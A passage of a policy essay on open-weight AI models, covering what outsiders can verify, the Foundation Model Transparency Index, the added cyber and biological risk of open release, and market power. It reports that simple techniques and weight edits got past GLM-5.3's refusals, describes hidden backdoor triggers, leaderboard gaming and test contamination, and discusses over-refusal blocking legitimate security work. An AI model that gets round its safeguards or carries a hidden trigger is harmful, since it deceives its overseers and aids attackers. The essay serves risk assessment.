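The model then gave far fewer harmful answers. The same direction also worked on copies of the model that the researchers had trained on other kinds of bad advice, so different harmful training seems to produce a similar internal change, which a developer might be able to monitor for. However, the researchers created the fault deliberately in a fairly small model, and faults that arise by accident in a frontier model may be less simple.

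A retraining experiment can show that a popular method works for the wrong reason. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, rewarding its answers at random. Its score on a standard set of 500 problems still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards did little for Llama or Ai2's OLMo.

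Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had already seen the test problems. For *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), they gave it the first 60% of each question, and it completed the rest word for word in about 55% of cases, compared with about 4% for a Llama model. It completed none of the questions this way when the problems were published after its release. Companies could settle such questions by measuring how far their training data overlaps with the tests they report. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it scored had disclosed this overlap.

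Open weights can reveal some of the training data. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues gave open-weight models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that each model would continue with exactly the next 50. They multiplied the probabilities of the individual tokens, which paid interfaces usually hide or show only in part. For the whole continuation to have a probability of at least 50%, the model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average, since 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5. Llama 3.1 70B met that 50% threshold for 42% of the first Harry Potter book.

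Most of the models tested had memorised very little of most books. Testing for memorisation can give strong evidence that a model was trained on a text, but it cannot prove that a developer did not use the text, because a model may be trained on a book without being able to reproduce it.

The main results of these studies come from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load. Retraining it would take several times as much memory. The open models closest to the frontier are therefore the hardest for independent researchers to examine, and nobody is obliged to examine them.

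### What stays hidden after release

Researchers can learn far more about a training dataset by searching it than by studying the weights of a model trained on it. Nobel and colleagues mention an investigation that found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open dataset. The investigators could look for the images because the dataset was public, whereas a model's weights alone would not have given them a list of files to check.

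The weights contain no record of tests that a developer ran but did not publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had tried 27 private versions on LMArena before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. Someone who downloads the version with the best score can test it again, but cannot tell from the weights that there were 26 others.

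Outsiders cannot tell from the weights whether the developer followed its own safety rules. Meta published Llama 4 without a public assessment against its safety framework, according to Özcan and colleagues. Outsiders could run their own tests on the model, but they could not find out what Meta had tested or why it had judged the release acceptable.

Information about use and incidents is even harder for outsiders to get, because it arises after the developer has finished the model. The developer of a closed model has logs that it could share, but there may be no central record of how people use an open model or what incidents occur.

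Outsiders can check least about models that a developer has not released at all. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by such a model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). The same model was behind OpenAI's claim a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians can verify those results without the model. According to The Next Web, OpenAI says the others could contain errors.

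Outsiders cannot tell from the manuscripts how many problems the model failed to solve, how much computing power and human help it needed, or how good it is outside mathematics. Examining gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, would not help either. SB 53 requires no public report on an unreleased model, so the public knows about this one only because OpenAI chose to share the model's work. A company that used a similar model to improve its own software might have no reason to mention it.

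### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored developers on their disclosures since 2023. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced their latest index on 9 December. It has 100 indicators worth one point each, of which 34 cover the resources that go into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company responds to problems.

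Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to submit reports on their flagship models as of May 2025. Seven did, and the researchers compiled reports on six other companies from public sources. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then submit corrections or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, followed by two other companies that sell mainly to businesses, Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

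The five developers of open-weight models averaged 50, and the eight closed developers averaged 35. The difference comes mostly from a few unusual companies. Without IBM and AI21 Labs, the remaining open developers (DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) averaged 30, as did the closed developers without Writer.

The two groups do disclose different things. Averaging the scores of three well-known developers of each kind gives the following shares of the available points:

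| Topic | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta (open weights) | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model, such as its size and design | 75% | 8% |
| Computing power and its environmental effects | 26% | 4% |
| Size and contents of the training data | 20% | 0% |
| How the company obtained the data | 22% | 22% |
| Risks and how the company evaluated them | 13% | 47% |
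| Safeguards on the model | 7% | 67% |
| Monitoring after release | 10% | 57% |

The open developers lead partly because anyone who downloads a model can see its size and design. The closed developers disclose more about risks and safeguards, but outsiders have fewer ways to check what they say. Only IBM published enough code and prompts for others to repeat its risk evaluation.

IBM answered nearly every question, which shows that a company can do so, though IBM may have had less to lose than a frontier developer. It put the total cost of its model at $10 million, a small sum in this industry, and it advertises trustworthiness to business customers. Google told the researchers that exact figures for computing power and model size, combined with other details, could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. Anthropic gave a general answer about proprietary information for 27 of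 the 100 indicators.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before falling to 41. The fall overstates the loss of transparency because the researchers made the index harder, keeping only nine indicators the same and adding 55 new ones. The share of invited companies that submitted a report also fell from 74% to 30%, and companies that write their own reports score about twice as high as the rest.

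Changes at individual companies are better evidence of a decline in transparency. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and its score on the index fell from 60 to 31. Since the index covers models from before SB 53 took effect, it can't show whether the law has reversed any of these changes.

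### Objections to the index

Within weeks of the index's first edition, a group of open-model researchers objected in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, Gyges and colleagues, 2023) that it measured how well a company documents a commercial product. In the version on its blog, EleutherAI points out that GPT-4 received half the points for methods and basic facts about the model, although OpenAI had disclosed nothing substantial about how it made GPT-4.

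BLOOM-Z, an open research model, lost points for not stating how many people it affected, which its makers could have learned only by monitoring their users. The critics who objected to this had a stake in the matter, since they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had, but their objection is still fair.

The 2025 edition addresses part of the criticism. It covers only companies, requires more specific information, and counts an evaluation as reproducible only if the company publishes the code and prompts. But releasing the weights still directly earns one point, the same as publishing a log of changes. A researcher who wants to study a model would value those two very differently, so the scores on individual topics are more useful than the total.

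EleutherAI also predicted that companies would hire staff to write whatever the checklist rewarded. In 2025 the index team gave companies sample answers, and almost all of IBM's answers followed their format. A standard form is meant to produce uniform answers, which are easier to compare, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a company has become more open or better at filling in the form. The index awards points for what companies disclose, and nobody checks the disclosures against company records.

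### How far the comparison with software holds

A reviewer can find the line in an open-source banking program that blocks a withdrawal larger than the customer's balance, but a model has no such line that makes it refuse to explain how to make a poison. The refusal results from billions of multiplications, and studies like the one by Soligo and colleagues explain only part of how such behaviour arises.

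Finding a hidden fault is hard even in software. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test computer were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, and found that someone had planted a backdoor in it. He caught it largely by luck, after others had missed it. Once he had located it, others could confirm the finding, and Linux distributors withdrew the bad version within days.

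Suppose someone has trained a model to write insecure code whenever a request contains a secret three-token phrase. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible phrases, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 32 years. Researchers with the weights can search more efficiently, but no known method can guarantee that a large model has no such trigger. A company that checks a downloaded model for secret entry points, as Brooks recommends, can therefore find some but cannot rule out others.

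Fixing a model also differs from fixing ordinary software. An outsider who finds a bug in a program can send its maintainers a few corrected lines, which they can read before accepting. Outsiders can seldom correct a model by editing a few weights. Someone has to train it again, which may change billions of weights, and the only practical way to review the result is to test it. People who have built their own versions on the old weights must repeat their work or keep the fault. A closed developer can replace the model for all its customers in an afternoon, so in this respect a hosted model is more like well-maintained software than an open-weight model is.

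Nobel and colleagues explain that a "copyleft" software licence requires anyone who distributes a modified program to share it on the same terms. Most model licences do not require this, and the permissive ones common among open-weight models let a company train its own version and keep it secret.

The comparison with open-source software fits open-source AI much better. With the training data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints, researchers can look for the source of a fault, change the data and train a corrected model. They still need money for the training, unlike a volunteer repairing a small program.

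### Access for vetted researchers

Vetted access lets approved researchers study a closed model more deeply than ordinary customers can. A developer might let them work on its own computers, where they could read activations, retrain a copy or use a version without filters. It can also share material that doesn't come with open weights, such as anonymised usage logs. Researchers could then answer many questions that they couldn't answer with open weights alone, and the developer could still withdraw the model.

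The main weakness of researcher access is that the developer usually chooses the researchers and can end their access, so they have the same reason as METR to stay on good terms with the developer. Five of the 13 companies in the index disclosed that they give outside researchers free use of their models, but only Amazon and IBM gave statistics on who gets special access.

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for a large online platform's non-public data, and the platform generally has to provide the data if the regulator approves. None of the three American state laws on frontier models gives researchers a comparable right. Such a right would make vetted access much more useful, though regulators would need enough expertise to judge the requests, and developers would need protection against leaks.

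The following table compares the questions outsiders can answer with each kind of access. It assumes that vetted researchers can study the model's internal workings and some usage data, and that auditors can demand records and interview staff.

| Question | Open weights | Public disclosure | Vetted access | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do other people get the same test results? | Yes | No, though published code and prompts help | Yes, while the developer keeps that version available | Only if the auditor tests the model |
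| What happens inside the model when it misbehaves? | Partly, as far as current methods allow | Only what the developer has studied and published | Partly, as far as current methods allow | Usually no |
| Does further training weaken the safeguards? | Yes | Only the developer's own findings | Yes, if researchers may retrain a copy | Only if the auditor tests this |
| Did the developer train on a particular book or test? | Sometimes | Yes, if it publishes the data | Sometimes; more often if researchers can search the data | Yes, if the data records are complete |
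| Did the developer leave out unfavourable test results? | No | No | Seldom | Yes, if it kept the results |
| What do people use the model for? | No | In summary | Yes, for use on the developer's own service | In part, from the developer's logs |
| What has gone wrong since release? | No | Only what the developer reports | In part, from usage data | Yes, for incidents the developer recorded |
| Which unreleased models does the company use? | No | Only those it chooses to mention | Only those it shares | Yes, if the audit covers internal use |
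| Does the company follow its own safety framework? | No | Only by its own account | Seldom | Yes |

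## How much risk open weights add

The important measure of an open release's danger is its marginal risk, or how much risk the release adds. Anyone who downloads a model can measure how well it writes malicious code or answers questions about viruses, but the results don't show marginal risk because attackers may have other ways to do the same thing. Tests in 2026 suggest that marginal risk is rising quickly for cyberattacks. There is less evidence for biological weapons, and it is mixed.

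### The marginal-risk method

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out the method behind the present debate. The 25 authors include university researchers and people at Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish or host open models. Their method takes one kind of misuse at a time:

1. Name the threat: what attackers would do, who they are and what resources they have.
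2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new or improved defences could deal with the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds nothing to the existing risk, and a filter that catches fraudulent emails may work just as well on those a model wrote. Analysts can also compare open release with selling access to the same model through an interface, but then they have to examine how well the closed model's safeguards work, because people get past those too.

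Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had good tools for this, and defenders could use the same tools to find and repair flaws in advance. The researchers knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used an open model. Defenders also had better access to their own systems, which would help them use AI. The researchers concluded that open models added little risk, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

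The same method does not always favour open release, and it gave the opposite result for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models let people with no special skill make such images of a particular person, victims had already suffered harm, and plausible defences were weak.

Kapoor and colleagues also graded seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete, but noted that an incomplete study may still be right. If nobody has measured the added risk, it could be high or low, although people on both sides sometimes treat the lack of evidence as support for their own view. The method also can't weigh the risk of a release against its benefits or assess dangers that nobody has thought of.

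The added risk also depends on which existing models count as the baseline. In November 2026 the American start-up Reflection rated the cyber risk of its open-weight model Beam as "Limited". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam outperforms all Western open-source models on cyber offence but falls short of the leading open-source models. Attackers would therefore have had access to stronger models even if Reflection had withheld Beam. Reflection went further than the 2024 method by also counting the benefits for defenders.

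This reasoning is sound for a model that trails its open competitors, though, as with DeepSeek's tiers, one careless release by another developer can loosen the standard. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) makes a similar argument about countries. He wants the United States to develop safer open models because Chinese ones would keep spreading abroad even if it gave up on open weights. Neither argument covers a model that is more dangerous than any other available for download, which should be compared with closed models and their safeguards.

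### How far open models trail on cyberattacks

In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released its first public estimate of the gap between open and closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

In one part of the evaluation, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. AISI rated 18 of the tasks as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, and eight as needing ten or more years of experience. In the other part, each model had ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

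In a separate evaluation of GLM-5.2, the US government's testing body, CAISI, downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

| Evaluator and test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
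| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None; worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

AISI summarises its results as a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The summary fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier, which was not at the frontier of cyber ability even then. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not tune its setup for them.

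Estimates of the gap in general ability are similar. Özcan and colleagues report that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that open models trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch AI has since put the gap at about four months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts it at four to eight months, based on data from outside AISI.

When the frontier moves fast, a model that is a few months behind can be much less capable. CAISI tested models on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. A model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can, and it earns points for partial progress. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%.

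But to measure the closed models' full ability, CAISI switched off their outer safety filters for this test. The public can't use those models without the filters, so an attacker who can't get past them may find GLM-5.2 more useful than a closed model that scores twice as high.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap with the best closed models in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that it reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. On ExploitBench, however, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

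One success in ten attempts understates the risk if attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed about 65% of the time. But the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, while a failed attempt on a real company might alert its staff. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had directed it to do so and given it initial access.

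### GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Zhipu warned that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, Anthropic published its own evaluation, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

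Anthropic gave GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of its 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a harder test that Anthropic designed, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Kimi K3 and a recent DeepSeek model scored zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

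Zhipu published an open model with results similar to Mythos Preview's on ExploitBench less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. AISI had warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the sudden improvement that Mythos Preview brought, and Zhipu's model did repeat it, at least on this test.

Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes a further trial in which the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack. This took eight hours of computing, $20.40 at Zhipu's prices and 20 minutes of a person's attention. That person was presumably a security specialist at Anthropic, and a beginner might not have known what to ask for or how to tell whether the result worked.

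The evaluation also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude. After Anthropic altered the weights of its downloaded copy of GLM-5.3, the model refused only 6% of harmful requests and could still do most of its ordinary work.

Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has argued for compulsory testing of open models, so Anthropic benefits if people think GLM-5.3 is dangerous. It adds that altered copies of open models are already common and that running GLM-5.3 takes an enormous amount of computing power. The computing requirement would stop many amateurs, but probably not a criminal group with money to rent chips.

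CAISI had already published an assessment on 17 September, which also found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. CAISI has no model to sell, although it belongs to a government that regards China as its main competitor in AI. The main finding therefore does not depend on Anthropic alone, but the success rates against the safeguards come from Anthropic.

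Tests of the earlier GLM-5.2 show why refusals are hard to measure. The French non-profit SaferAI found that the model refused none of its offensive cyber tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish testing it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but never refused to develop an attack on a known flaw when nobody stated a bad purpose.

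Security engineers ask for working exploits every day to check whether a flaw is serious. A model that refuses all these requests is useless for this work, but granting them all would also help attackers, who can leave out their motive. The developer of a closed model can verify who its customers are. Developers can't do this once they release a model's weights, so any help they allow for defenders is also available to attackers.

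### What attackers and defenders gain

All of these evaluations took place in test environments, and none included a count of real attacks. They show what an attacker could do with an open model. The size of the added risk also depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

When open models lag behind closed ones, defenders have time to use the best closed models before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But finding a vulnerability protects people only after someone writes a fix and they install it, so the value of the lag depends on how quickly this happens.

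Suppose a software maker releases a patch on the day a closed model finds a flaw, and half of the remaining vulnerable computers install it each month. If an open model with the same ability appears four months later, about 6% of the computers are still vulnerable. If it appears after seven months, fewer than 1% are. If half of the computers take six months to install the patch, 63% are still vulnerable after four months and 45% after seven.

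A lag of four to seven months is therefore valuable to people whose browsers and phones update automatically. It is much less valuable to owners of hospital equipment and factory machines, which may run old software for years. Open models will also find flaws that the selected defenders missed.

Defenders benefit from open models too. In the best-known example, Hugging Face turned to open models after the July attack when closed models refused to help, though this is a single case.

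Two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 was about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Graphistry said it was the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for such work. It also suggested that Zhipu, the model's developer, might have distilled GLM-5.2 illegally from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Zhipu did not respond to a request for comment. If it did distill them, better closed models also help open models catch up sooner, which shortens the lag that is supposed to protect defenders.

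Open models are also cheap. AISI calculated the cost of short tasks that both models in a pair solved reliably. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. The lower prices could let small hospitals check their systems more often and let criminals attack more hospitals.

Applying the 2024 method to cyberattacks now gives a different answer. Open models can produce working attacks in tests, and for several months they have been close to the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. The assumption that defenders have better tools still holds, but only for a few months at a time and mainly for defenders approved by closed developers. How much harm open models add depends on how fast people repair their software, which model evaluations cannot measure.

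### Biological weapons

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI models now outperform experts with doctorates on written biology tests that involve answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment failed. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological tasks, and it refused none of the tasks that had both peaceful and harmful uses.

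CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. But CAISI measured only the frequency and detail of the answers, not their accuracy, and a detailed wrong answer could waste an attacker's time.

According to *BioTIER* (2026), a paper that proposes a new test for refusals, Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known kinds of biological weapon. Safeguards of this kind run on the developer's servers, so an open-weight model of the same ability could not have them.

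A good written answer may not help someone who has never worked in a laboratory. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. They also thought that information might not be the main obstacle.

The best evidence on practical skill comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only.

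The trial's main measure, which the researchers chose in advance, was how many people completed the core series of tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), and five without it (6.6%), so the researchers found no benefit from AI on this measure.

So few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a large effect. By a standard approximation, the AI group's true success rate could be anywhere from about nine percentage points lower than the other group's to six points higher. A six-point increase would nearly double the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

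The trial is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about today's models. By CAISI's measurements, GLM-5.2 is about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025, so people can now download models that are probably better than those the participants used. The trial is also no evidence about trained biologists, who need less help with hands-on lab work and might gain more from a model's knowledge.

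The trial did not test the effect of open weights either. It compared AI with no AI, but the marginal risk of an open release also depends on how well closed models refuse dangerous requests. An open model of equal ability adds nearly all of AI's effect if closed models' safeguards work, but much less if attackers can easily get past them.

A lag of several months between closed and open models helps defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. When a closed model finds a flaw in a browser, defenders learn what to repair. If a closed model could help someone make a dangerous virus, health authorities would not learn from that which virus to expect, so they could not start on a vaccine.

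Even a very fast response would take longer than the lag. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators in Britain and the United States first authorised vaccines about 11 months later. Producing and distributing enough doses for most people took much longer.

Authorities could still use a few months' warning to work on defences against many diseases, such as checks on orders of synthetic DNA, stocks of protective equipment and earlier detection of outbreaks. But these defences take years to set up, so the warning would mostly help countries that had already begun.

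The evidence that open models add biological risk is weaker than the evidence for cyberattacks, but the possible harm is greater and defence is slower. People who want proof of added risk before restricting a release can correctly cite the trial's main result, while those who think a small chance of an epidemic is enough to justify restriction can correctly cite its wide range of uncertainty.

### Safeguards that might survive release

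Once people run a model on their own machines, only the safeguards in the weights remain. The usual one is training the model to refuse harmful requests, which is often easy to undo.

Companies that host open models can keep some control over their use. Large models need many chips, so many customers rent access to them instead of running them on their own computers. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with these hosts to monitor use. But a determined attacker would rent ordinary computers and run the model there, where the host couldn't monitor it.

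Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models showed no loss of ability on other subjects. When the researchers then trained them on up to 300 million tokens of such text, they resisted learning the missing knowledge more than ten times as well as models protected after training by other methods.

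Filtering makes an attacker supply the knowledge that the developer left out, which is a real obstacle for someone who doesn't have it. But the same experiment found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if it is given in the request or the model can search for it. A model that reasons well and has access to scientific papers may not need to have been trained on them. The models tested were also very small by current standards, and larger models may be able to infer missing facts from related facts.

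The developer also has to decide which texts to remove from trillions of tokens of training data. A filter that is too narrow lets dangerous material through, while one that is too broad makes the model less useful to doctors and biologists. *BioTIER* describes the same difficulty with filters on requests, which may block legitimate scientific questions. It proposes giving different users different levels of access, but nobody can enforce those levels once users have downloaded the weights.

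Modular training is meant to avoid some of these mistakes. The developer trains the model so that knowledge of a dangerous subject collects in certain weights, then deletes those weights before release. It could keep the full model for vetted scientists and publish the reduced version. Anthropic has mentioned research of this kind with the company AE Studio as a promising way to make open models safer.

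In an earlier experiment, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) used a version of this method to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The method worked better than ordinary filtering when some texts had the wrong label, because related knowledge tended to collect in the same weights even when the label was missing. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as much retraining as it did after a common method of making a finished model forget. That is a considerable improvement, but a patient attacker might still do the extra retraining, and the model was far smaller than any frontier model.

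Both methods suit biology better than cybersecurity. A developer can leave out much of virology and still have a good general assistant. But a model's ability to find security flaws comes largely from its understanding of programs, and programming is one of the main things customers pay for. Removing that understanding would ruin the product, so a good open model for programmers will probably also be able to help attackers.

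Hedlin wants the American government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety. Few open developers can afford to test filtering and modular training on much larger models, and the money could pay for those trials. Hedlin also suggests sharing the safety methods with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

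AISI thinks that several safeguards together could reduce the risk meaningfully, but that none now available guarantees safety.

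## Whether open release reduces the power of a few firms

A 2024 essay from Chatham House, a research institute in London, argues that decentralising power over AI should be a policy goal in itself, comparable to antitrust policy, and recommends open-source AI as a way to achieve it. How well this works depends on the kind of power. A firm with market power can raise prices or dictate terms because its customers have few alternatives. A firm may also control the most capable systems, including some it never sells, or influence the rules governments write for its industry. Open weights have given customers more alternatives but have done much less to reduce the other two kinds of power.

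### Power over customers

Any company with enough servers can sell access to an open-weight model, while only the developer or a partner it chooses can sell access to a closed one. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a memo from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, lists Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that sell access to open-weight models. It argues that competition among these hosts pushes prices toward the cost of computing.

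Suppose a model costs $2 per million tokens to run. If it is closed, its developer might charge $8. If several hosts offer the same weights, they will undercut each other until the price is close to $2. The licence can limit how far the price falls. Alibaba sought a share of the revenue from companies that host the best version of Qwen 3.8. If that share were 20%, a host would need to charge $2.50 to cover its costs.

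Competition among hosts also can't eliminate their suppliers' profit. If $1.50 of the $2 pays for chips and chip prices rise by 20%, every host's cost rises to $2.30, and customers pay the difference.

Open models are often cheap, but low prices alone don't prove that hosts compete. AISI found DeepSeek V4-Pro far cheaper per task than a comparable closed model, but part of that difference may come from a more efficient design. The prices different hosts charge for the same model would be better evidence of competition, especially if they fell whenever a new host entered.

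Many developers now use open-weight alternatives to the largest firms' models. According to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese open-weight models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, and American models made up 36.5%. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2% of tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% at their peaks in 2025. By April 2026, models from Chinese laboratories handled more than 45% of weekly tokens on OpenRouter, though this figure may include some closed models.

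These numbers measure different things, and neither measures market share. Downloads don't show how much a model is used, since a company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while a student may download ten and use none. OpenRouter's customers chose a service built for switching between models, so they are probably more willing to try a cheap new model than a bank with a long contract is.

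The figures also suggest a new dependence on a few Chinese companies, which release most of the strongest open models and license them more generously than American companies do. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of the Chinese models have one of two standard licences that let anyone host them without payment, compared with 29% of the American ones. Customers who build on these models rely on the same companies for better ones, and DeepSeek's December policy already allows it to withhold its strongest models.

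A developer can also influence what its model tells people. The Manhattan Institute cites a finding by CAISI that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, even when people ran downloaded copies. Customers can retrain an open model to correct this, which they can't do with a closed one, but they have to notice the problem first.

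### Control of the most capable systems

Open weights make abilities that were previously the best available widely accessible, but the newest models remain closed. Chatham House gives the example of BLOOM, an open model that more than 1,000 researchers built together and released in July 2022. It was comparable to GPT-3, which OpenAI had offered to customers two years earlier. The gap has since narrowed to months, but a firm with that lead can use its unreleased models to develop the next ones.

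Training a new frontier model is too expensive for most organisations. Adapting an existing one costs far less, so open weights let small companies enter the market for specialised products. They also help some larger competitors catch up, as Chinese laboratories did by first building on Llama. But a company that depends on other people's base models can't decide when a more capable one will appear.

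Access to the same weights doesn't give everyone the same power either. At 13 chips per copy, a university with 100 chips could run seven copies of a trillion-parameter model, while a company with 100,000 could run almost 7,700. If the model can do research, the company could have it do about a thousand times as much as the university could. Chatham House therefore also wants governments to invest in public computing power.

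The firms that own the computing power are closely connected. Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, reports that Britain's competition authority found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Microsoft also owns about 27% of OpenAI, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentator's newsletter. A customer who leaves OpenAI for an open model on Microsoft's cloud therefore still pays Microsoft. Venzke (2024), in *NTIA’s Balanced Approach*, argues more generally that concentration elsewhere may cancel out the competition that open weights create among applications.

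### Open release as a strategy

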